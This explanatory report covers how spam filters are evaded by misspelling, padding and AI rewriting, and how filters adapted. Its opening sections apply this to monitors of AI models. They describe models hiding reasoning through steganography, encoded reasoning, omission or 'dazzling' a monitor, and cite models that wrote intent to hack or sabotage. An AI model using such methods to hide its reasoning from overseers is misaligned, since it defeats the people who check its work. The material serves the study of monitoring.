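# Evasion of text filters by disguised and coded language, and what it suggests about AI models hiding reasoning from monitors

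## What text filters and AI monitors read, and how writing can hide meaning from them

Filter evasion is the practice of wording or spelling a text so that an automated filter misclassifies it but the intended reader still understands it. Spammers have done this for more than twenty years, and extremists, users of censored platforms and people attacking chatbots do it too. AI companies now run similar programs on their own models' output, including the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Some researchers fear that models could learn to hide their reasoning or intent from those programs. How serious this risk is depends partly on what the programs read and partly on how the meaning is hidden, since respelling a word and leaving a thought unwritten require quite different defences.

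### How a text filter reaches a decision

A text filter, or text classifier, is a program that reads a text and scores how likely it is to belong to an unwanted class, such as spam or hate speech. The simplest filters use handwritten rules, such as blocking every message that contains a certain word. In their textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call such rules fragile because language and circumstances change and because words interact. For example, a rule that counts "love" as praise must also handle "don't love". Most filters therefore learn from examples that people have labelled.

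A filter of this kind turns the text into numbers called features, such as the count of words from some list, or a 1 if the text contains an exclamation mark and a 0 if it does not. Training gives each feature a weight, which is positive if the feature is evidence for the class and negative if it is evidence against it. The filter multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products and a constant to get z, and converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a short film review, where the class is "positive review". The review has three words from a list of positive words, each with a weight of 2.5, and two from a list of negative words, each with a weight of −5.0. With four other features and the constant, z is 0.833 and the score is 0.70, so the program labels the review positive.

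The same example shows why disguise works. If the reviewer respells the two negative words so that they no longer match the list, a person still reads the review the same way, but the program's negative count falls from 2 to 0, z rises by 10, and the score goes above 0.9999. Newer systems learn their features from data instead of using lists that people write, and some developers ask a large language model to label the text. Both approaches capture more of what a human reader would notice than a word count does.

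Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a filter acts. In Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page of course material, one email scores 0.99 and another 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless emails (false positives) but lets more spam through (false negatives). To evade the filter, a message only has to score below the threshold, even if it would look suspicious to a person.

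### What a monitor of an AI model reads

A monitor is a program, usually a language model itself, that reads what another AI model writes or does and flags signs of misbehaviour. It may read the model's outputs (the answers it gives), its actions (such as the commands it runs or the files it changes), and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering or acting). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, describes how the developer's system can then block a flagged response, replace it with a safer action, or pass it on for closer review.

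Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. This chain of thought is worth reading because, in the simplest form of training, developers reward only the final result. The reasoning can therefore contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intent to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning when they misbehaved.

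Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why models' reasoning appears in the text they write. The first is that some reasoning has to be written down. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes up through a stack of layers and can return to the lower ones only through text the model has already written. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, therefore has to go through the text, which serves as working memory. The second is habit, since models tend to write out their reasoning on easier tasks even when they don't need to. Habit doesn't guarantee that any reasoning will appear, and necessity guarantees only that some will, so the text may include the harmless part of a plan and omit the incriminating part. Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor this reasoning fragile because changes in training or design could remove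 it.

### Rare misconduct and false alarms

At a given threshold, a filter or monitor's true positive rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. If bad cases are rare, nearly every flag can be wrong even when both rates look excellent.

If 100 of 1,000,000 transcripts of AI models at work contain real misconduct, a monitor with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% will catch 95 of them. It will also flag 1% of the 999,900 harmless transcripts, producing 9,999 false alarms. Only 0.94% of its 10,094 flags will be correct, so a reviewer would have to read about 106 flagged transcripts for each real case. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here. Jurafsky and Martin use the same proportions to show that a program that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time, even though it finds none of the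 cases it is meant to detect.

Even if the monitor caught all 100 bad transcripts, the share of correct flags would rise only to 0.99%. Cutting the false positive rate to 1 in 100,000 would help much more, leaving about ten false alarms and making roughly nine flags in ten correct. Axelsson (1999) reached the same conclusion about programs that detect break-ins to computer systems. The false alarm rate limits their usefulness and may have to be as low as 1 in 100,000, which he thought was perhaps unattainable. The University of Texas at Austin's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* add that people ignore or switch off a system that raises too many false alarms.

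How much a false alarm matters, though, depends on what happens next. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with a high false positive rate can still be useful where the model can easily generate its action again. The 9,999 false alarms are a much heavier burden if a person must read each one than if software can automatically prompt the model to try again.

### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories set out the standard model of hidden writing in 1983. In it, two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape, but they can communicate only by notes that the warden's people carry. The warden lets a note through if he can read everything in it and it seems harmless, so the prisoners have to hide their plan in innocent-looking notes.

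According to Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, Simmons used the story to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location. Each side had to know whether the other's equipment could secretly send out more information than the treaty allowed.

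In Simmons's own solution, the prisoners expected the warden to forge notes, so each note carried extra data to prove who had sent it. They hid the secret message in that data, where a warden who studied only the wording would miss it. Simmons explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that the prisoners could use l of the r bits of proof for the secret message, which left r − l bits of protection against forgery and did not affect the open message.

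Anderson and Petitcolas distinguish between passive wardens, who read messages and raise an alarm when they find something forbidden, and active wardens, who alter messages to destroy any hidden content, whether or not they have found any. Their example of an active warden is a postal censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, which prompted the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The change kept the apparent meaning but destroyed any hidden meaning that depended on the exact word, and the puzzled reply hinted that there was one.

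Spam filters and most monitors are passive wardens, since they read and score text and leave any action to another process. A developer would be an active warden if they had a second model paraphrase the first model's reasoning before the first model continued from it. Rewriting has limits, because a warden who changes too much ruins the legitimate message, and some hidden messages survive a change of words. Anderson and Petitcolas imagine a message carried by the places named in a short story and their order, which nobody could remove without reworking the plot.

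### Five ways to hide meaning

Suppose someone wants to tell friends "The party is on Friday" and keep it from an observer who reads all their messages.

Obfuscation changes the spelling, symbols or spacing of a text so that a filter misreads it but a person can still read it, as in "The p@rty is on Fr1day." Users of computer bulletin boards wrote like this in the 1980s, according to one theory to get past the operators' word filters. Encoding rewrites the text by a reversible rule, and the result looks odd and is unreadable without the rule. Writing the sentence backwards, as "yadirf no si ytrap eht", is about the weakest such rule. Coded language gives ordinary words or symbols a second meaning that an in-group understands, as in "The dentist is on Friday" among friends who have agreed what "dentist" means.

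Steganography hides a message inside innocent-looking text so that an observer does not suspect the message exists. For example, the first letters of a shopping list of peas, apples, rice, tea and yoghurt spell "party". Omission leaves out the revealing part, as when a writer who is asked about the week describes only Monday to Thursday.

| Form | What the observer sees | Who must be able to read it | What would expose it |
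|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Misspelt or oddly punctuated text | Any ordinary reader | A human glance, or normalisation: converting the text to a standard form before a filter scores it |
| Encoding | Text that is plainly strange | Anyone who has the rule | The strangeness itself; working out the rule then gives the content |
| Coded language | An ordinary sentence, perhaps slightly out of place | Members of the group | Knowledge of the group, or a word that keeps turning up in odd company |
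| Steganography | Ordinary text about something else | Whoever knows the method and holds any key | Statistical differences from innocent text, or what the recipient does afterwards |
| Omission | Ordinary text with a gap in it | Nobody | A mismatch between the text and what the writer goes on to do |

Most of these methods are limited because the intended reader must still understand the text. Spammers write to strangers, so they can only distort words in ways that strangers can work out, and a program that reverses the usual distortions has a fair chance of recovering the words. A group that teaches its code words to newcomers risks revealing them to the people who monitor it.

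Encoding a message hides its content but reveals that something is being hidden. Anderson and Petitcolas distinguish cryptography, which conceals a message's content, from steganography, which conceals its existence. They mention a British police force that found enciphering its radio traffic was not enough, because criminals reacted when they noticed encrypted signals nearby. Steganography avoids this problem but requires the sender and recipient to share a method that the observer cannot apply, whereas leaving information out requires no recipient or key.

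### When the writer is an AI model

A spammer writes for a customer. A model writing a chain of thought writes mainly for itself, since its later steps build on the text of its earlier ones. This changes who must be able to read the hidden part, and it makes it important to know whether the model is only passing information on or also thinking in the disguised form. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, separate three behaviours on this basis:

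- **Steganographic messaging:** the model hides information it already has inside innocent-looking text.
- **Encoded reasoning:** the model works step by step in a form that others cannot read, and makes no attempt to look innocent.
- **Steganographic reasoning:** the model works through one problem inside text that appears to be about another.

For example, a model that already knows a total is 42 and hides the number in a recipe is messaging. A model that adds up a column of figures in private symbols is doing encoded reasoning. In steganographic reasoning, the model would write a recipe in which each instruction hides the running total, and it would have to read that total back to get the next one right. Schulz and colleagues distinguish all three from an unfaithful chain of thought, in which the displayed reasoning does not match the real reasoning but need not contain a hidden message.

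*Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy on the forum LessWrong, divides the cases differently. It treats steganography as one branch of encoded reasoning and calls omission "partial verbalization". It adds "dazzling", in which the model hides nothing but persuades the monitor that its behaviour is harmless, for example with justifications made up afterwards or with sheer length. It also lists linguistic drift separately, where a model's reasoning slides into clipped grammar, mixed languages or invented words. Strange passages can come from this drift, so a monitor that treats every one as a secret will raise false alarms.

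The opposite mistake, trusting whatever looks normal, is harder to correct. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, liken the auditor of an AI model to Simmons's warden and ask what the auditor could compare the model's reasoning with. (They use "steganographic" and "encoded" reasoning interchangeably, unlike the definitions above.) On the classical definition, steganography succeeds when nobody can statistically distinguish the text from innocent text, so detecting it requires a stock of text known to be innocent. No such stock exists for model reasoning, and building one is circular because it would require already knowing which reasoning hides something. Normal reasoning also varies considerably between models, so a sample from one may be a poor standard for another.

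Their alternative is to measure how much the text helps its readers. The auditor gives the same passage to a receiver, an agent that can decode any hidden content, and to a sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability that cannot. Each agent's gain is its score on some task with the passage minus its score without it, and the "steganographic gap" is the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's. If a passage lifts the receiver from 40% to 90% correct and the sentinel from 40% to 45%, the gains are 50 and 5 points and the gap is 45. In principle this works even when the text is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text. The result depends heavily on the choice of sentinel, because a weak one may lack the skill to use a passage, which would make open reasoning look hidden.

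This test cannot detect omission. If a model does not write down the revealing step, the passage contains nothing that the receiver can use and the sentinel cannot, so the gap is zero. The evidence then has to come from the model's outputs and actions, or from its internal activity.

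## Misspelled spam and filters that learn words, 2002–2005

The first spam filters relied mostly on handwritten keyword rules, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000). In *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (American Scientist, 2007), Brian Hayes gives the example of a rule that rejects any message with "Free softwares!!" in its subject line but misses the next message, which advertises "Cheap softwares!!"

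Even so, crude rules caught a lot of spam. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) found that a rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and flagged only 1.2% of his legitimate mail. He spent about six months writing such rules, but the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

### How many ways there are to spell "Viagra"

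Changing one letter is enough to get a word past a keyword list. On a humorous web page, Rob Cockerham calculated that there are 600,426,974,379,824,381,952 ways to spell "Viagra". He counted the characters that could stand in for each letter (twelve for the I) and multiplied the counts, 3 × 12 × 17 × 2 × 3 × 17, to get 62,424 spellings. He then allowed any of 192 characters in each of the seven positions before, between and after the letters, which multiplies the total by 192 to the seventh power.

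Hayes rejects the larger number because customers could not read most of those strings. He points out that if any number of characters could be inserted, "vicar general" would count as a spelling of "Viagra". He estimates that there are a million or more readable spellings if only spaces and punctuation can be inserted and letters can be doubled. That is still far too many to list by hand, and spammers can also avoid the name by writing "the little blue pill".

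### Graham's filter, step by step

Graham instead let a program work out which words mattered. Researchers had published similar filters in 1998, but his essay made the idea popular. He started with two collections of about 4,000 emails each, one of spam and one of legitimate mail. The program split every email, including its formatting code and headers (the technical lines that record the sender and route), into words or word-like strings called tokens. It counted how often each token occurred in each collection.

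From these counts it calculated the probability that an email containing the token was spam. If a token occurs b times in B spam emails and g times in G legitimate ones, then

p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

with each of the two ratios capped at 1. The 2 is a deliberate bias against false positives, since Graham thought losing a real email much worse than receiving a spam. In a simpler account of the method that leaves out the doubling, Graham gives the example of "cash" occurring in 200 of 1,000 spams and 3 of 500 legitimate emails. Its probability is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.006), or .971. With the doubling it would be .943.

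The program ignored very rare tokens and kept every spam probability between .01 and .99 so that no single token could decide the result. It gave a token it had never seen a probability of .4, slightly favoring innocent mail, because spam tends to use familiar words.

When a new email arrived, the program picked the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lay furthest from .5 in either direction and combined them:

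P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅))

The filter sent an email to the spam folder if its combined spam probability was above .9. One spam in Graham's essay contained "madam", "promotion" and "republic", each with a spam probability of .99, but also "shortest" at .047 and "sorry" at .082. Its fifteen tokens gave a combined probability of .9027, just above the threshold.

This is a "naive" Bayesian filter because the formula treats the tokens as independent. In fact, tokens such as "money" and "back" often appear together, so the formula counts much the same evidence twice. That pushes results towards 0 or 1, so P is better read as a score than as a true probability. The formula also leaves out how common spam is overall. Graham (2003) explains in *Better Bayesian Filtering* that the proportion of spam in his mail changed so much from hour to hour that an average seemed worthless.

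In the month to 10 January 2003, an improved version of Graham's filter let through four of the roughly 1,750 spams he received. By then he had counted five false positives in about 7,740 legitimate emails, or 0.06%, but he did not trust that figure because the sample was so small. Graham was a programmer, and the filter was trained and tested on his own mail. The word "Lisp", a programming language, worked almost as a password for writing to him, and spammers had no way of knowing that. For this reason, he wanted every user to have a separately trained filter.

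### Why "V1agra" was worse than "Viagra"

A year after the first essay, Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that his filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of .9848 and "V1agra" one of .9998. Expressed as odds (the probability divided by one minus the probability), these are about 65 to 1 and 5,000 to 1. The disguised spelling was therefore roughly 77 times stronger as evidence of spam than the correct one.

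Odds also make the combining formula simple, because the filter in effect multiplies the odds of the separate tokens. The .9 cut-off corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. An innocent token with a probability of .2 has odds of 1 to 4, so each one the spammer adds divides the total by four. For an email whose only other telling token is the drug's name, the combined score falls like this:

| Innocent tokens added | Score with "Viagra" | Score with "V1agra" |
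|---|---|---|
| 0 | .985 | .9998 |
| 1 | .942 | .9992 |
| 2 | .802 | .997 |
| 3 | .503 | .987 |
| 4 | .202 | .951 |
| 5 | .060 | .830 |

Two innocent tokens bring the plain word below the cut-off, while the misspelling needs five.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. First, Graham's rule in January 2003 was to give any token found only in spam a probability of .9999 if it had occurred more than ten times, and .9998 otherwise. If the rule still held in August, the .9998 for "V1agra" was an assigned value, not a measured rate, and would mean only that he had seen the spelling a few times and never in a legitimate email. Second, "Viagra" scored unusually low for him because he corresponded about spam and the word often appeared in his real mail. For someone who never discusses the drug, both spellings would score near the maximum. Misspelling the word still wouldn't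 help the spammer, but it might not raise the odds of being classed as spam 77-fold.

A misspelling could work if the filter had not yet learned it, because it would score about .4 and barely affect the result. Graham argued that a spammer would have to be the first to use nearly every misspelling in the message, and would otherwise just teach the filter new ones. A program that invented a new spelling for each email could have done this, but Hayes found few signs of such programs in his own mail. He collected 113 spellings of "Viagra" from about 10,000 spams, then searched all 88,324 messages in his three-year collection. A few spellings, such as "VtAGGReA", appeared only once each, while "V1agra" appeared more than 400 times. The most common spellings were the correct ones, and his filter caught nearly all of the messages regardless of spelling.

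### The catalogue of evasions

Graham thought there were only two ways past a Bayesian filter: use fewer bad tokens or add more good ones. Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, sorted the tricks then in circulation more finely:

- **Tokenization attacks** break up the units that the filter counts, for example by putting spaces or formatting code inside a word.
- **Obfuscation** covers letter substitution and also technical encodings of the text. (The definitions in the previous section treat encoding separately.)
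- **Weak statistical attacks** add random material, such as dictionary words or passages from books.
- **Strong statistical attacks** add material chosen because it is likely to look legitimate, perhaps with feedback on which messages got through.

They also mention sending messages that contain almost nothing but a link, and adding random characters to defeat filters that look for exact copies of known spam.

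The first two types mostly failed for the same reason as "V1agra". Legitimate email rarely contains broken pieces of words, so the pieces are evidence of spam. In Graham's filter, a lone letter S in the subject line had a spam probability of .9427. He thought that if spammers got good enough at this to matter, a filter could remove the spaces and punctuation and look for dictionary words in what remained, an early form of normalisation.

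The evidence on random padding was mixed. Graham, in *Plan for Spam FAQ*, argued that neutral words could not help spammers because only the fifteen most telling tokens counted. Wittel and Wu tested padding on two other filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, using a very short advertisement for spyware removal. They added between 10 and 400 words, making 1,000 versions at each length. CRM114 never passed one as legitimate. With 100 random dictionary words, SpamBayes passed none either, though it marked 978 of the 1,000 as "unsure". With 100 common English words, it passed 943, and it still passed 735 after training on the original advertisement.

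Wittel and Wu started from a single spam, so their test is weak evidence of how often padding would succeed in general. It does show that which words are added matters more than how many, and that an attack that defeats one filter can have no effect on another. CRM114 classifies messages by sequences of words, and Wittel and Wu suspect that the jumbled common words formed sequences it associated with spam.

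### How many innocent words a spammer needs

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured padding on a much larger scale. They trained two filters on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate, and tested them on 10,000 later emails from different users. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which uses the same weighted sum and logistic formula as the film-review example in the previous section. They set both to a false positive rate of 10%, which is high, though they attributed some of it to users' labelling errors. Then they calculated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

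Random dictionary words made things worse for the spammer. So many spams already contained random words that such a word was, on average, a sign of spam. Other ways of choosing words did better:

| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test emails sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common in ordinary English | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 | None |
| Common in English but rare in spam (best source) | 112 | 149 | None |
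| First good words found by testing the filter | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Best good words found by testing the filter | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

To test the filter, the spammer needs an email account that it protects. Lowd and Meek's method edits an email until it sits right at the filter's spam threshold, then adds one dictionary word at a time to see which words get it through. They note that sending tens of thousands of test emails may be reasonable for a spammer trying to reach ten million inboxes, but not for one trying to reach a thousand.

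The more accurate filter was also easier to beat in this way. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spams than naive Bayes under normal conditions, partly because it gave a few words very large weights. An attacker who found those words needed only nine of them to beat it.

People disagreed at the time about whether padding was a real threat. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, John Graham-Cumming's 2006 review in Virus Bulletin, cites Lowd and Meek as finding that random or common words do not work against naive Bayes. That is fair for those two methods, since common words were needed by the thousand. But the 112-word list came from a different method, comparing public collections of English and of spam, which needed no feedback from the filter.

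Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They padded the spam in half of their test emails, added that half to the training data with extra weight, and tested the retrained filters on the other half. Before retraining, padding with the best words had cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by 99.9% for maximum entropy. Afterwards, the filters no longer treated the overused words as signs of legitimate email, and both blocked about as much padded spam as they had blocked unpadded spam before the attack.

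That result probably overstates how well retraining works. The retraining and test spam drew on the same list of 1,000 words, and the spammer had no chance to find new ones. Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can search. Retraining also gives spammers a way to influence the filter. Nelson and colleagues (2008) showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training emails could make SpamBayes unusable by filling them with ordinary words, which the filter then learned to treat as signs of spam.

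### Filtering as a game with costs

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried to get ahead of this cycle by designing the filter to account for the spammer's response. They describe filtering as a game in which both players' moves carry a penalty. The spammer gains when a spam gets through but loses a little with every change to it, because changes take effort or weaken the sales pitch. The filter's owner gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes, and loses much more by blocking a real email than by letting a spam through.

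The spammer's best move is to make the changes that bring the score below the threshold with the least effort, provided delivery is worth that effort. In the earlier example, getting the "Viagra" message through takes two added words, and getting the "V1agra" message through takes five. If delivery is worth the effort of adding four words, the spammer would pad the first message but not the second. The filter can apply the same reasoning in reverse. When a message looks innocent, the filter calculates which spams such a spammer would have turned into exactly that message, and counts their probabilities toward the message being spam.

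Dalvi and colleagues tested this on emails from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam and 2,412 legitimate. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam that got through and lost one for each word added. In the setting with the mildest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam emails when they were unaltered and all 481 when they were padded. The filter that anticipated the padding missed 93 and blocked no legitimate emails, while the ordinary filter blocked two. A spammer would hardly ever send obvious spam unaltered, so the filter treated legitimate emails that looked like obvious spam as less suspicious.

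These figures assume that each side knows the other's costs exactly, and that the spammer knows the filter's weights but does not realise that the filter has adapted. Lowd and Meek call this unrealistic. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for several rounds, the filter's performance swung between two levels. The filter stopped treating the spammer's padding words as signs of legitimate email, so the spammer dropped them. The filter then began to treat them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them.

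### Graham's forecast and spam written by AI

In August 2003, Graham predicted that the only trick likely to succeed was rewriting spam in less spammy language. He thought this would be hard because a mortgage advertisement can scarcely avoid "refinance" (spam probability .9612) or "mortgage" (.9995), and any euphemism has to be one that other spammers haven't already overused. Spam software could misspell words and insert random ones, but it could not rewrite a message. "It would take AI to do that," he wrote. He also expected neutral wording to sell less.

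Spammers could also evade filters without rewriting their messages, since Lowd and Meek's padding worked, at least against a filter that many users shared. Dalvi and colleagues simulated a spammer who swapped words for synonyms from a dictionary database, without using AI, and the ordinary filter missed 408 of the 481 spams. But the simulated spammer knew the filter's weights and could use any listed synonym, whether or not the result still read like a sales pitch. Rewriting spam so that it remains usable is harder, but large language models can now do it with little effort.

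Spammers have started using language models. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the email security company Barracuda to study unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They assumed that people had written nearly everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used that older mail to calibrate programs that detect AI-written text. According to TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, language models wrote about half of the spam by April 2025. The estimate for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier, was about 14%. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes AI use in such advanced attacks as at an earlier stage.

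It is less certain that evasion is the purpose. The lead author, Wei Hao, told TechRepublic that attackers mainly use AI to evade spam filters and to reduce errors. In Columbia Engineering's account, he mentions only better spelling and grammar, with no change of strategy, and says these improvements make spam harder to detect. Clean spelling, unlike "V1agra", removes a clue that filters had relied on. The study cannot show how much of this spam reached anyone, because it used emails that Barracuda had already detected.

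Direct tests suggest that rewriting does help spam get past filters. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) used language models to rephrase phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money. The accuracy of Gmail's filter fell from 97.88% to about 92%. This understates the effect on phishing detection, because accuracy also counts legitimate emails, which nobody had rephrased. Of the 400 phishing emails, Gmail's filter missed 4 in their original form and 49 or 51 after rephrasing, depending on the version. For SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, the misses rose from 4 to between 43 and 60. Graham was right that rewriting would hurt filters, but both still caught at least 85% of the rewritten emails.

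AI-written text may also contain telltale signs like the "1" in "V1agra". *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025) trained a classifier on features of style, including the number of imperative verbs, the density of clauses and the use of "I" and "we". The classifier reached 96% accuracy. However, signs of AI authorship are weaker evidence of bad intent than "V1agra", because many people now use AI to write legitimate emails, while almost nobody writes "V1agra" in one.

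Graham's expectation that spam would have to become dull to get through has held up less well. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) sent test emails to 7,700 participants. Messages that a model tailored to each person using information it found online drew almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. The advantage was the same whether people or a model had written the generic emails, so it came from the personal details and not from fluent prose. The study measured clicks on phishing emails, not purchases from advertisements, but it suggests that a message can persuade people without the language of mass advertising.

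Defenders can also use language models as filters. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro on email, using a collection of 3,300 real messages and 19,800 synthetic variants. Both models detected phishing well without special training but did poorly at distinguishing spam from legitimate mail. An unwanted advertisement and a newsletter someone signed up for can contain the same words.

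## How email filtering moved beyond the words of the message, 2005 to today

A filter that learns words can use a disguised spelling as evidence only after that spelling has appeared in the spam it learns from. From about 2005, developers tried to solve this by restoring the intended word before the filter scored the message. They also relied more on things that are harder for spammers to change than wording, such as the computer that sends the mail, the website it advertises and the bank that receives the customer's payment.

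### Recovering the intended word

SpamAssassin adds up points for every rule a message matches and, by default, treats a total above 5 as spam. One of its rules looked for "Vagira", "Vigara", "Viaggra" and "Viaegra". Rules like this take a lot of work to maintain and easily miss disguised words. In *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, Lee and Ng tried a program that generates such rules, and its rules failed on 6 of 12 disguised words.

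Their own program, from 2005, works out the most probable original of a disguised message. It models the spammer as spelling out intended words one letter at a time. The spammer may type each letter correctly, replace it with another character, add a meaningless character or leave the letter out. The program receives only the resulting characters, so the intended letters are the "hidden" part of the hidden Markov model.

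Each of these steps has a probability. Common words are more likely to be the intended ones, and a character is more likely to stand for a letter that it resembles in shape or sound. The program then searches for the series of words with the highest overall probability. Given "mortg3ge", it changes the 3 to an "a" because its dictionary of 45,475 words contains "mortgage" but not "mortgege" or "mortgige". Because it judges characters by resemblance, it can also handle substitutions missing from its training examples, such as "<" for "c". This mattered because Lee and Ng had corrected only 160 lines of spam by hand to train it.

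On 606 other lines of real spam, the program recovered 796 of 849 disguised words, or 93.8%. It also solved 59 of 60 spellings of "Viagra" from Cockerham's web page. Its mistakes were mostly real words in the wrong place, as when a garbled "we can guarantee" became "the cuban guarantee". It also had trouble with words missing from the dictionary, turning "kournikova" into "our nikolai". A second version that allowed for unknown words got that name right but recovered only 781 of the 849 disguised words. Lee and Ng saw no innocent word turn into a spam word, but they did not run a spam filter on the repaired text to see how much more spam it would catch.

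The program was also slow, processing 240 characters a second. An email of 2,400 characters would take ten seconds, and a provider that received ten million of them a day would need about 1,160 such computers running nonstop. *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation* (Lee et al., 2007) described a smaller model because the original had too many states for practical use.

### Look-alike characters and WordAdjust

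Another form of normalisation, which takes much less computation, deals with characters that look the same. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's writing systems, has different numbers for the Latin C and the Cyrillic С. A spammer can swap them so that a filter no longer recognises a word that looks unchanged to a reader. Liu and Stamm (2007), in *Fighting unicode-obfuscated spam*, built a tool that converts all such variants of a message to one form and passes the result to SpamAssassin, whose existing rules can then recognise the words. Spammers had a reason to swap characters because filters had started to penalise their earlier trick of sending the text as a picture.

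A tool of this kind needs a list of characters that look alike. Fu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Safeguard against Unicode Attacks*, produced one by measuring visual similarity. Sørensen and Larsen (2008), in *WordAdjust*, used that list in a student project that also repaired scrambled and misspelled words. To find scrambled words, their program looked for words with the same length and letters as a known spam word. To find misspelled ones, it split words into overlapping pairs of letters and counted how many pairs matched in nearly the same position. "Replica" has six pairs, and "re*plica" keeps five of them, four shifted by one place, so the program would treat the two as the same word.

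Sørensen and Larsen disguised the spam words in 150 spam emails, then ran their program to undo the disguises. Undoing look-alike characters or scrambling raised the average SpamAssassin score by 2.9 points, or 56%, and undoing misspellings raised it by 2.7 points, or 52%. These figures overstate how well the program works, because it was reversing disguises that Sørensen and Larsen had made from the same word list. Judging by the percentages, the disguised emails already averaged a little over 5 points, the usual threshold, so the rise in the average does not show how many more emails SpamAssassin would have caught.

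Sørensen and Larsen's other test is more informative. They collected three sets of 100 real spam emails that SpamAssassin had missed, and the repairs pushed 10, 8 and 12 of them over the spam threshold, or about 10% overall. The share may be lower in a normal installation, because they had switched off SpamAssassin's online lists of known senders and links, which might have caught some of the same emails. They also tested no legitimate mail, so the false positive rate is unknown.

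### Using the disguise as evidence

Turning "V1agra" back into "Viagra" discards a useful clue, since in Graham's filter the misspelling was much stronger evidence of spam than the correct word. A filter could instead look for signs of disguise without decoding it. This proved difficult because ordinary email is full of typing errors, emoticons and strange web addresses, which also look like disguise to a program. A simple classifier that Lee and Ng trained to tell disguised lines from ordinary ones was right 70% of the time on a test set where guessing would score 50%. A version of their hidden Markov model reached 84%.

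Sharma and Lewis of Proofpoint, an email security company, got better results with a narrower question. Their 2006 paper, *Exploiting spammers' tactics of obfuscations for better corporate level spam filtering*, describes a classifier that checks whether a word is a disguised form of one of about 700 words that spammers often disguise. Part of the check is a similarity score that ignores letter order, so "mrogtgae" matches "mortgage" perfectly and "mortal" scores only 0.55. The classifier was right about 96% of the time on single words.

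Sharma and Lewis then added its result to Proofpoint's filter as one more signal, and tested the filter on 400,000 spam and 112,000 legitimate emails. They reported that missed spam fell by half and false positives hardly changed. Overall accuracy rose by only about 0.3 percentage points. Both results can be true only if the filter was already catching more than 99% of the spam, so a new signal could add little. The company was testing its own product, but its test has an advantage over the WordAdjust test because it measured what the new signal added to a complete filter.

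### RETVec and the position of a misspelled word

Neural text classifiers first use a component called a vectorizer to turn each word into a list of numbers. Many vectorizers look up words, or pieces of words, in a fixed vocabulary. A new misspelling either has no entry in that vocabulary or is split into pieces that carry little information about the original word.

*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a vectorizer that Google built to avoid this. It has no vocabulary and instead writes the Unicode number of each character in a word, up to 16 characters, as 24 binary digits. A small neural network then condenses the resulting 384 digits to 256 numbers. The team trained the network on 88.8 million distinct words from 157 languages, plus random strings. They made 20 versions of each, 16 of which had missing, added, replaced or swapped characters. Training moved the network's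 outputs for versions of the same word closer together and pushed those for different words apart.

The network should therefore still place a misspelling it has never seen near the original word, and what a spam classifier has learned about "Viagra" will largely apply to the misspelling too. This has the same effect as normalisation, but it needs no dictionary and produces no corrected text. It also avoids the slow search through possible words that made Lee and Ng's program impractical.

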